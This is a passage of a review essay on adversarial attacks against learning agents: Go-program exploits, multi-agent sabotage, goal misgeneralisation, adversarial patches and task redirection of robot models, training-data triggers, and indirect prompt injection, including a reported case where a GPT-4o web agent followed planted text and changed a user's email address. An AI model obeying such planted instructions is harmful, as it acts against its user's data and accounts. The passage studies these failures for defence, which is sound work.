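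An experiment to show provoked aggression would need to count the victim's attacks as well as its defeats, and compare the number of attacks with and without the manipulation. The sumo result supports the weaker but still uncomfortable conclusion that a machine trained to attack may attack a figure that is kneeling still, and that an adversary who optimises only for winning can discover this by accident.

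### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

The robots' games left open the possibility that only mediocre agents have this weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go is a board game in which players take turns to place stones, surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. The number of positions the search examines per move is called *visits*. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

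The attackers could run KataGo's network on any board position but could not see its parameters. They trained an adversary on games against a frozen KataGo, learning only from the adversary's own moves. The adversary also searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game, they started training it against early, weaker versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger ones, and then to versions that searched more.

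The first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. It tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points, then passed too, which ended the game. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They then trained another adversary against the patched program. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. Training this *cyclic attack* took a lot of computation, about 14 percent of the amount used to train KataGo. The attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. KataGo still lost 82 percent of games with a million visits per move and 72 percent with ten million, though each figure comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits can take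 more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players but beats a program that beats professionals. An agent's average performance can therefore be a poor measure of its reliability.

Whether the attack worked on other programs depended on who carried it out. The trained adversary won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It planned its moves by predicting how KataGo would reply, so its predictions were often wrong against other opponents. An expert Go player on the research team then studied the game records and tried the method by hand. He won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and once even gave it a nine-stone head start. He also beat Leela Zero. Other people later used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

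The programs therefore shared a weakness, but the exact sequence of moves that exposed it differed between them. A person who understood the weakness could adapt to each program's replies. Similarly, an attacker who prepares on a surrogate may learn what kind of mistake to expect from the real victim without being able to predict its individual actions. Even this knowledge can go out of date, as an early version of the cyclic attack, trained against an old KataGo network, did not transfer well to later ones.

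### Why KataGo fails in one way and the robots fall apart

Against an adversarial opponent, the runner in You Shall Not Pass loses its ability to run, while KataGo can still play Go but makes one kind of mistake about one kind of group of stones. Whether an agent keeps its skills affects how predictable its behaviour is, and the two cases suggest several reasons for the difference between them.

A humanoid robot has to set the forces on its joints many times a second to keep its balance, and slightly wrong forces can make it fall. Wang, Gleave and colleagues note that in these simulations an adversary can often win by causing small changes to the victim's actions. KataGo, by contrast, chooses from a list of legal moves, so a slight error in its evaluation will often leave its choice unchanged, and even a bad move leaves a legal position on the board. The robot's errors also compound, as described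 earlier for driving and imitation learning, because each stumble puts it in a posture that it seldom met in training.

Search probably narrows KataGo's failures further. If the network misjudges one position by chance, its better judgements of neighbouring positions can outweigh the error. A mistake is more likely to persist when the network makes it across a family of positions, as it does with rings. The adversary's win rate fell from 97 to 72 percent as KataGo searched more, which fits this explanation. But search can't fully explain why the failures are narrow, because KataGo without search also lost through narrow mistakes, either by passing too early or by losing its ring.

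The networks' activations also provide some evidence. Wang, Gleave and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. The robots' activations looked unusual overall, but researchers studied the robots and KataGo with different methods, so the contrast is only suggestive.

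An attacker can easily plan a game around KataGo's narrow failure, and the person who carried out the attack by hand did so repeatedly. An operator watching KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning would usually have had no useful warning. The estimate was typically over 99 percent for most of the game, and often did not fall until one move before KataGo lost the ring. In some games it swung wildly near the end.

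### Three defences and new adversaries

Gleave and colleagues tried to defend the runner by training it further against the adversary that beat it. The adversary's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 percent. But a runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play a normal opponent. A runner trained against both did better, though the normal opponent's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 percent. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as before. They won by lying in the runner's path and tripping it, so the retraining seems to have protected the runner from confusion but not from physical obstacles.

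KataGo's developers began adding positions from the cyclic attack to the program's training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the latest KataGo. In the other, they replaced the convolutional neural network that Go programs normally use with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. The table shows how newly trained adversaries performed and how much search the victim could use.

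| Defended program | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
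| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences held, but they made attacks harder. One adversary won 81 percent of games against the program from the nine-round defence, and almost none when that program searched eight times as much. A win rate is therefore close to meaningless without the number of visits, which measures how much the program searched. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

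Defending against a fixed attack is comparatively easy. In each round, the retrained victim quickly learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95 percent of the time. But it did not learn the general lesson about rings that a novice can pick up from a short explanation, and a ring of a different size or with different stones inside could still fool it. Testing only for rings would also have missed the "gift" attack, which was a new kind of attack. The adversary induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating board positions then stopped KataGo from taking back the stone it needed.

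*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster way to look for such weaknesses. Its method, MADRID, searches directly for situations in which a game-playing policy fails, without training an opponent. This could reduce the resources needed for testing, but finding a situation in which an agent fails does not show that an opponent could bring it about.

### What the victim practised with

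Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because the vision transformer was vulnerable too. An agent that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may never explore the positions that would expose a mistake. The Go experiments don't test this directly, but a much smaller experiment in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) shows how much a training partner can matter.

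Simulated robots were trained to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human moved about on the other side of a road. Neither could cross the road, so the human could affect the robot only through the robot's observations. Each robot received the exact positions of everything as 12 numbers, so it had no images to misread. During training, the human took random steps. The robots earned close to the maximum return of 6.

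Lim and Soh then trained new humans to make each robot's return as low as possible. Typically, the human loitered near a corner of the map and the robot stopped moving. In one example, the robot froze on its way to the second box and stayed frozen until the episode ended.

Some of these humans did as much damage to robots they had not been trained against. One robot's average return fell by 6.05 points, to below zero, against a human trained on a different robot. A robot that delivered one box and then stood still until time ran out would have earned 0.5, so in at least some runs this robot must have failed before delivering the first box.

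The original random steps had kept the human within a small part of the map. Lim and Soh trained a second set of robots beside a human who walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, which covered much more ground. Against the adversarial humans, these robots averaged at least 5.27. Their networks still gave weight to the human's position, so they hadn't learned to ignore the human. Lim and Soh suggest that the robots had seen the human in enough positions to respond sensibly.

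The result is encouraging, but a map with one walking human is much easier to cover than a busy street. Lim and Soh also don't make clear whether they trained new adversaries against the second set of robots. If they didn't, the robots' success counts for little, given the Go experiments. The experiment does show that an agent's response to strange behaviour can depend on which ordinary behaviour it has seen. Developers can control what an agent sees in training more easily than they can anticipate attacks.

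### Attacking a team through one member

Agents that work together depend on one another's behaviour, so an attacker can harm a whole team by manipulating one member. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a team of five units in the strategy game StarCraft II that fought an enemy team with the same mix of units. They trained a policy to choose the actions for one unit that would most harm its team, then altered that unit's observations so that it would take those actions. The team's win rate fell from about 99 percent to zero.

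Before altering any observations, the researchers took direct control of the unit and compared several ways of choosing its actions over 500 games each. The team won 3.4 percent of games when the unit acted at random and none when it followed the optimised policy. Nearly all of the damage therefore came from losing one useful member out of five, and the optimised policy could add very little. A simple attack on the unit's observations did less harm than random actions, with the team still winning 28.7 percent of games.

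The optimised policy produced distinctive behaviour. The unit left its team at once and hid until the others were almost defeated. It then moved into the enemy's sight, usually backed away, and died, sometimes luring team-mates along with it. When the researchers manipulated only what the unit saw, it behaved in much the same way, with occasional lapses from which the attack quickly recovered.

*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared how StarCraft teams behave under different attacks. When the attack altered the agents' observations, they seemed to try to fight normally but acted chaotically and failed to cooperate. When it targeted their rewards, they fled. When it worked through one agent's actions, that agent hid behind the others, who fought as usual until they lost. A team's win rate would not distinguish these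 behaviours.

To show that one member misled the others, an experiment has to find changes in their behaviour that its absence wouldn't explain. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, made some progress on this. During training, a second learning agent with a view of the whole game picks a harmful target action for each team-mate. The adversary's reward for each step is then

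r + λI

where r measures damage to the team's task, I measures how far the adversary's behaviour moves the team-mates' predicted actions towards the targets, and λ sets the balance between the two. The second agent gave fairly definite targets to team-mates that were easy to influence. For one that was hard to influence, its targets were vaguer, and the attack settled for keeping that team-mate away from its best action. So even within one team, the attack could steer some members and only disturb others.

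Li and colleagues tested whether an adversary's behaviour could mislead other agents, using ten small physical robots whose task was to gather in one place. One of the ten was the adversary. Under four rival attacks, it drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the nine left the group and joined it. The rival attacks serve as a control because they also deprived the group of a member but did not change where the others went. The result is good evidence that the adversary influenced another robot, although only one of the nine was fooled and the attack was meant to keep all the robots apart.

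In a StarCraft battle, the same method split the team so that some units met the enemy before the rest arrived. The survivors spread their shots over many targets when they should have concentrated them. This looks like misdirection, but the team might also have become disorganised because it lacked a reliable member.

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection against the work of Li and colleagues. They say that in their own experiments, one randomly acting member could severely increase a team's failure rate, but they give no figures. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another attack, which needs no traitor and makes the team members' observations inconsistent with one another. In several of the 22 test tasks, it matched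 or beat attacks that required more information about the team.

Peng and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing member by attacking from outside the team. They control neutral parties, such as other cars on the road or StarCraft units that belong to neither side. These adversaries earn rewards for damaging the victims and delaying their task, and don't need to know the victims' rewards. On four StarCraft maps, the victims' win rate fell from at least 95 percent to 10 percent or less. In a simulated highway with three victim cars and three adversarial ones, it fell from 100 to 12 percent, and at a simulated intersection from 72 to 28 percent.

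Retraining the victims caused problems here too. On one StarCraft map, it raised their win rate under attack from zero to 80 percent but cut their win rate without an attack from 95 to 35 percent. On another map, an existing defence designed for two-player games raised the win rate to 82 percent, but the rate fell to 38 percent after Peng and colleagues changed the number of adversaries and trained them again.

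These effects are large, and a neutral car needs no special access to cause them. But the main results only compare an attack with no attack. They don't show how often the victims would fail beside neutral cars that drove at random, or how many failures happened because a car was physically in the way. Gleave and colleagues' masking test could help separate physical obstruction from the effect of what the victim sees. If a victim that can't see the neutral cars still crashes or gets stuck just as often, the cars are acting as obstacles, and the attack provides little evidence about how the victim responds to what it perceives.

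## Telling competent failure from incompetent failure

KataGo's lost ring and the runner's fall are examples of two kinds of failure. An agent fails *competently* if it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, and *incompetently* if it can no longer act effectively towards any goal. The distinction comes from research on agents that nobody was attacking, so applying it to manipulation takes some care.

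### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes incompetent from competent failure in agents placed in environments unlike those they trained in. In a *capability generalisation failure*, the agent does nothing sensible. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a different reward from the one it trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misgeneralisation" for AI models that draw the wrong general lesson from their training data.

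The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels and learned to reach the end reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

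The goals "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" would both explain this behaviour. To find out which fitted better, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. But the agent's estimate of future reward, which its training method also produces, was highest just before the wall. Anyone using that estimate to identify the agent's goal would have expected it to stop there.

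This kind of failure can look like partial success from the score alone. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment on 50,000 test levels, in which the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 percent, so the trained agent was mostly picking up coins that happened to lie in its path.

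Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce skills that work in new places, and another goal that correlates with the intended one during training. With too little variety, agents tend to memorise sequences of actions that fail elsewhere. More varied training may therefore replace incompetent failures with competent ones, unless it also separates the two goals. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. In the grid worlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), varied training did not eliminate it, and training that concentrated on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result was more robust.

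In all these experiments, researchers rearranged the environment but left the agent's view of it accurate. Langosco and colleagues mention adversarial disturbance as another way test data can differ from training data, but they did not test it. An attacker can change the disturbance at every step to suit its plan, whereas a moved coin stays where it is. A disturbance may also damage the perception an agent needs to use its skills. Researchers therefore need to test an agent under a specific manipulation to learn whether it will fail competently.

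### When a goal explains behaviour

Saying that an agent "appears to pursue" a goal can be little more than an impression. Langosco and colleagues make it more precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. One explanation treats the agent as pursuing some reward function R. The other treats it as a *device* d, a fixed rule that reacts to whatever it meets without aiming at anything:

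p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over the candidate reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over the candidate devices d

The weight η is how plausible each candidate goal is judged to be beforehand. The weights must add up to 1, so a longer list of goals leaves less weight for each. This makes it harder to explain arbitrary behaviour by inventing a goal that fits it. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

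The researchers tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they constructed to represent each kind of failure. The formula gave a path to the goal's old location a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed. It gave 7 percent to a path that wandered at random for 50 steps unless it met a memorised route. The evidence that the wandering path showed incompetence was still weak. Its negative log-probability, where lower means a better explanation, was 69 under the device explanation and 72 under the goal explanation, compared with 30 and 14.1 for the path to the old location.

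Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments, that sensible weights are hard to choose, and that the method does not naturally fit systems with several agents. Attacks often involve several agents, so a practical test has to be cruder.

### Four questions about an observed failure

A tester needs recordings of the victim's actions and positions from runs with and without the manipulation. The tester can then ask four questions to help classify the failure.

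1. Does the behaviour stay coherent over time? A competent victim's actions build on one another within a single run. Getting the same failure in repeated runs isn't enough. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a language model's error varies between attempts, and call that share *error-incoherence*. In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers agreed that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent on this measure. So would a robot that always falls to its left.

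2. Does the victim still overcome obstacles? The CoinRun agent avoided enemies on its way to the wrong place. A car with jammed steering may also follow a smooth path, but it won't go round a parked van.

3. Does some other goal predict the victim's actions better than chance? Almost any behaviour fits some goal that an observer makes up afterwards, so the goal has to predict runs that played no part in choosing it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They used three-quarters of the pairs to fit a preference score for each object, and predicted which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73 percent of the time, against about 50 percent for guessing. A tester also needs a sensible baseline,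 like the program that only moved right. If two goals fit equally well, the tester has to create a situation in which they lead to different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did with the wall.

4. Does the behaviour recover when the manipulation stops? If a competent victim returns to its original task, it was probably pursuing the right goal on the basis of a false picture. If it sees the scene accurately and still heads for the wrong end, it has probably learned a wrong goal, and ending the attack won't stop it. The tester should watch the behaviour here and not the score. Putting the coin back at the end of a CoinRun level restores the agent's score without changing what it pursues.

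A failure is competent if the answers to the questions about coherence, obstacles and another goal are all yes, and incompetent if they are all no. Recovery shows whether the failure depends on the manipulation continuing.

Some failures will be only partly competent, and recording which skills survived is then more useful than forcing a label. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, and the agent learned to gather keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying. Both behaviours would be expected from an agent whose goal was to collect keys, but chasing the pictures achieved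 nothing.

### A runner, a Go program and a steered player

The table applies the four questions to three cases from earlier sections. Some answers are inferences, because the original experiments were not designed to provide them.

| Question | Runner that falls | Go program that loses a ring | Victim steered to a destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent over time? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overcomes obstacles? | No | Yes, except around the ring | Only if the attacker's plan does |
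| Another goal predicts its actions? | None known | "Win, treating the ring as safe" | "Reach the attacker's destination" |
| Recovers when the manipulation stops? | Unknown | Probably not while the ring is in danger | Probably |
| Type of failure | Incompetent | Competent | Competent behaviour, possibly without the victim's skill |

The runner could still run when researchers masked its view of the opponent for the whole game. That doesn't show whether a runner that has begun to stumble would regain its balance if its view changed halfway through.

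KataGo's failure is competent, but it is an awkward example of goal misgeneralisation because KataGo still seems to be playing to win and misjudges the state of the board. Competent failure is therefore the broader category, and includes agents that pursue the right goal while misjudging their situation. KataGo's mistake would also probably persist after the attack ended, because it depends on the position. An ordinary opponent who took over the game might still be able to capture the ring.

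A steered victim is harder to classify, because the attacker may be supplying the skill. In the "enchanting" attack, the attacker planned the victim's route, and CopyCAT worked even on untrained networks, which have no skill. Coherent movement towards a destination is therefore weak evidence that the victim is acting competently. A tester could add an obstacle that the victim can see but the attacker can't. If the victim goes round it and then continues towards the destination, at least some of the skill is its own.

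### Whether competent failure is more dangerous

Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than lost capability. They argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states, whereas lost capability risks only accidents. Skill lets an agent get past barriers that would otherwise limit the harm, and keep going for longer.

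Improving an agent can make its failures worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world changes and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is systematically wrong, a better model of the world helps the agent pursue the wrong outcome. The same should apply to false perception, because a better planner would more effectively carry out a plan based on a false scene.

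Brown and Young's results show that coherent behaviour is easier to predict once an observer has identified the goal. Identifying it beforehand is much harder. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. But Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more. They also found that preferences from an earlier stage of training could survive training on a new goal, so knowing an agent's latest task may not be enough to identify its goal.

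Incompetent failures can also kill. Suppose a factory robot's arm swings to a random place every second, and a worker occupies 2 percent of the space it can reach. The chance of at least one hit is about 10 percent in five seconds and 70 percent in a minute, and the danger depends on the arm's force and how quickly someone can stop it. An arm that competently stacks parts in the wrong place may never touch the worker, or may hit the worker at once if the worker is standing there, so the danger depends mostly on its goal.

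A small driving experiment supports both sides. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked the cameras of two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a simulated route of 1,130 metres. One attack added ghost objects to the images, another blurred the images, and a third imitated electromagnetic interference. The table shows results for the strongest version of each attack, applied to every frame. The safety factor starts at 1 and is multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

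| Agent | Attack | Route completed | Average distance from lane centre | Safety factor |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transfuser | None | 100% | 0.23 m | 1.0 |
| Transfuser | Ghost objects | 100% | 0.26 m | 0.054 |
| Transfuser | Blur | 65% | 1.47 m | 0.002 |
| Transfuser | Interference | 0.3% | 1.04 m | 1.0 |
| Interfuser | None | 74% | 0.14 m | 1.0 |
| Interfuser | Ghost objects | 100% | 0.19 m | 0.5 |
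| Interfuser | Blur | 9% | 5.13 m | 0.16 |
| Interfuser | Interference | 100% | 0.11 m | 0.6 |

With ghost objects in its view, Transfuser stayed in its lane and finished the route, but its safety factor corresponds to five collisions with other vehicles and one red-light violation. Under strong interference, it got about three metres from the start and committed no offences. In this comparison, it did more harm when it kept more of its driving skill. A monitor that checked only lane position would have found little wrong with the ghost-object run.

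Under the blur attack, by contrast, Transfuser wandered out of its lane and eventually got stuck, but its safety factor implies at least ten offences in two-thirds of the route. Transfuser therefore did the most harm when it had lost some of its skill but could still move. These results come from one route, and the attacks differ in strength, so they can't establish which failure is worse in general, but they are evidence against treating incompetence as the safe outcome.

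How often each kind of failure happens also matters. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer language models reasoned and acted, the more their errors varied between attempts, even when comparing longer and shorter runs on the same task. They expect failures on long tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, nobody was attacking those models, and variation between attempts is only indirect evidence that a model acted incompetently in any particular attempt.

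### Separate modules and single networks

How a system is built may affect which kind of failure to expect. In a *modular* driving system, separate components detect objects, predict movement, plan a path and control the car. An *end-to-end* system learns to map sensor data directly to a path or to driving commands.

A modular system can act competently even when its perception is wrong. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that the perception module typically passes on only a box and a label for each object. A fake pedestrian therefore reaches the planner in the same form as a real one, however odd the image was, and the planner can brake with its usual skill. Similarly, if the STOP-sign stickers described earlier made the detector miss the sign, the planner would drive on as it would on any road without one.

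The parts of an end-to-end network exchange long lists of internal numbers instead of communicating through such a narrow channel. A disturbance may push these numbers into combinations that never occurred in training, and later parts of the network may then respond erratically. Sahu and colleagues warn that disturbances can therefore affect driving non-linearly, and both of their agents left the lane under constant blur.

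But the blur result may have little to do with the design, since a modular car whose cameras show only a blur would also have trouble finding the lane. There are also clear counterexamples. The CoinRun agent, a network that maps pixels to actions, kept its skills when the coin moved. Transfuser kept its lane among ghost objects, although the attack left its other sensors working, which may have helped. A modular planner could also behave erratically if false objects appeared and vanished from one frame to the next.

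Interfuser offers a partial test because it adds a controller that applies safety rules to the network's output. Under strong interference, it finished the route with one collision, while Transfuser barely moved. But under blur, Interfuser strayed further from its lane than Transfuser and completed much less of the route. The controller also made the car so cautious that it ran out of time even without an attack.

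The designs differ less than their names suggest. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes advanced end-to-end models that contain linked modules, from perception to planning. What the modules pass to each other, and whether anything checks it, may matter more than what the design is called. Competent and incompetent failures can also share a cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that agents have fewer failures of both kinds when they judge more accurately whether they can reach a proposed target.

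Sahu and colleagues tested no modular system, and Kapse, in a literature review, notes a lack of studies that directly compare modular and end-to-end designs. A fair test would run both on the same routes under the same attacks and record lane keeping, collision avoidance and recovery separately. If the argument for modular systems is right, the modular car should brake smoothly for a ghost pedestrian, while the end-to-end car should more often swerve or wander.

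## Checking agents built on language and vision-language models

The game-playing agents described so far each have one task, fixed by training. An agent built on a language model gets its task in words each time someone uses it, and it also reads words in web pages, emails and images. An attacker can therefore try to change what the agent believes, what it tries to do, or both.

### One channel for facts and instructions

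A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and a vision-language model also accepts images. To make an agent, developers add software called *scaffolding* that shows the model a web page or a screenshot and carries out the actions the model writes, such as a click or a command. The agent usually plans in words before it acts.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) explains that the user's request, a spreadsheet cell and the body of a retrieved email all reach the model as one stream of text, with nothing in its structure to separate them. An attacker can exploit this weakness through *indirect prompt injection*, which means planting an instruction in material that the agent will later read. If the agent has login details or can use tools, it may then disclose data or make changes that nobody authorised (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026).

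*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a false claim led an agent to adopt a false goal. A user asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o to upvote a forum post. An attacker had planted text claiming that the upvote function had moved to another page. The agent followed the link, read a further instruction there, and wrote that its objective was to change the user's email address. It then typed in the attacker's address, saved the change and stopped, even though the scaffolding had shown it the user's real request at every step.

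### Attacks that make a robot fail

A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot by turning a camera image and a written instruction into movements. OpenVLA, for example, outputs seven numbers at each step, which set the change in the arm's position and rotation, and the state of its gripper.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, placed a small patch in OpenVLA's view in simulation. The robot failed 23.5 percent of trials without a patch and 28.3 percent with a patch of random noise. With a patch designed to push its commands as far as possible from the correct ones, it failed every trial. With another patch, designed to turn the arm away from its intended direction, it failed 89.7 percent of trials. The arm's movements were "chaotic and irregular", and sometimes took the end of the arm out of the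 camera's view.

Patches with the same failure rate can alter the robot's movement by very different amounts, which matters to anyone standing beside the arm. Two of the patches each made the robot fail in 99.8 percent of simulated trials, but one shifted the commands along the attacked axis by 14 percent of the largest possible error and the other by 21 percent.

Results on real robots vary more. Wang and colleagues found that the patch that always worked in simulation succeeded in just over 43 percent of 100 physical trials. When it succeeded, the robot moved erratically. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch cut a real robot's success rate from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on another, with 50 trials per condition. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues used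 a ball with an optimised surface texture to lower the average success rates of two models by 31.2 to 39.9 percent. Their study included both simulated and real robots. In a qualitative test in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a real robot failed every run under attack. The paper also notes that smoothing and mechanical redundancy can partly compensate for a robot's disturbed decisions.

### Attacks that choose the movement or the task

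Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tried to make OpenVLA stand still, using a patch that looked like an ordinary picture. Their main success rate counts any failed task as a successful attack, whatever the robot did. They also measured the share of steps on which the robot took the action the attack was meant to cause. The table gives averages from simulation.

| Condition | Tasks failed | Steps matching the chosen action |
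|---|---:|---:|
| No patch | 23.5% | 25% |
| White-box attack | 100% | 82% |
| Black-box attack | 86% | 67% |

An attacker who saw only the 100 percent figure would overestimate their control over the robot. Even under the white-box attack, the robot did not take the action the attacker chose on 18 percent of steps, and an undisturbed robot already took that action on a quarter of its steps.

Han and colleagues also showed a printed patch to a real robot arm while it was putting bread in a basket. In this demonstration, the arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed as soon as they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back.

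*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task instead of the one the user had requested. An earlier method prepared the disturbance from recordings of the robot doing the attacker's task, but a disturbed robot may stray from the recorded path and then need to act differently. Ye and colleagues instead ran the robot under the current disturbance and recorded the states it reached. They then gave the same model those states with the attacker's task as the instruction, and adjusted the disturbance to produce the resulting actions, repeating the process for up to 15 rounds.

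When the new method made small changes to the whole camera image, the robot completed the attacker's task in 85.2 percent of simulated runs, averaged over five models. The rate was 46.9 percent with the earlier method and almost zero with random noise. In layouts that the researchers hadn't used to prepare the attack, the new method's rate was 75.9 percent. In tests with a printed patch and a real arm, the robot picked up a watch instead of a toy bee in 8 of 15 trials with the new method and 4 of 15 with the earlier one. Fifteen trials are too few to show that the new method works better on real robots.

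The result from Ye and colleagues is good evidence of competent failure. They used one fixed disturbance for the whole run, which couldn't adapt to the arm's position, so the robot must have used its own skill for most of the reaching and grasping. CopyCAT, by contrast, chose a new disturbance at each step and could steer even an untrained network. Ye and colleagues note that their method depends on whether the model can work towards the attacker's task from the states it reaches.

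The control can be fragile, however. Some of the patches targeted a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Rewording the user's instruction without changing the task cut the strongest patch attack's success rate from 72.8 to 19.6 percent. On a variant of the model that wrote no reasoning and used different inputs, success was at most 12 percent, and the arm's path stayed closer on average to the user's task. Rewording made little difference to the whole-image attack, which still succeeded in 81.2 percent of runs. An attacker with a patch may therefore need to know the user's exact words and the exact version of the model.

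Attackers can also redirect a robot by making small changes to its instruction. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this attack and measured separately whether the robot failed the user's task and whether it reached the attacker's target. It included only cases in which the robot could do both tasks when asked directly, so inability was unlikely to explain a missed target.

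*TRAP* (2026) gives some idea of what robots do when an attacker fails to redirect them. Attacking only the model's written reasoning made the robot repeat a single pattern of action, and the model's internal activations were clearly different from normal. When the attack targeted the reasoning and the actions together, the activations stayed much closer to normal and the robot did the attacker's task more often. Depending on the attack, the same model could therefore lose competence or competently do the wrong task.

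*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with training data so that a trigger in the scene redirects the robot. In 500 simulated runs for each attack method, the robots nearly always approached the trigger, but in many runs they picked up an object and did not put it where the attacker wanted. Under one older method, the share of runs still on course for the attacker's goal fell by about 50 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it. Under another, it fell by 45 points between release and stable placement.

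### How often diverted agents complete the attacker's task

Some tests of web and computer-use agents measure separately whether an attack diverts the agent and whether the agent completes the attacker's goal. *WASP* uses working copies of a code-hosting site and a discussion forum, where the attacker can post only what an ordinary user could. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the attack diverted it, then a script checks for completion. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, made similar measurements in 864 tests in which text planted on a web platform was meant to make the agent harm the user's computer or leak its files. They started the agent at the planted text and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

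| Test | Agent | Diverted | Completed attacker's task | Completions per 100 diversions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *WASP* | GPT-4o | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8 |
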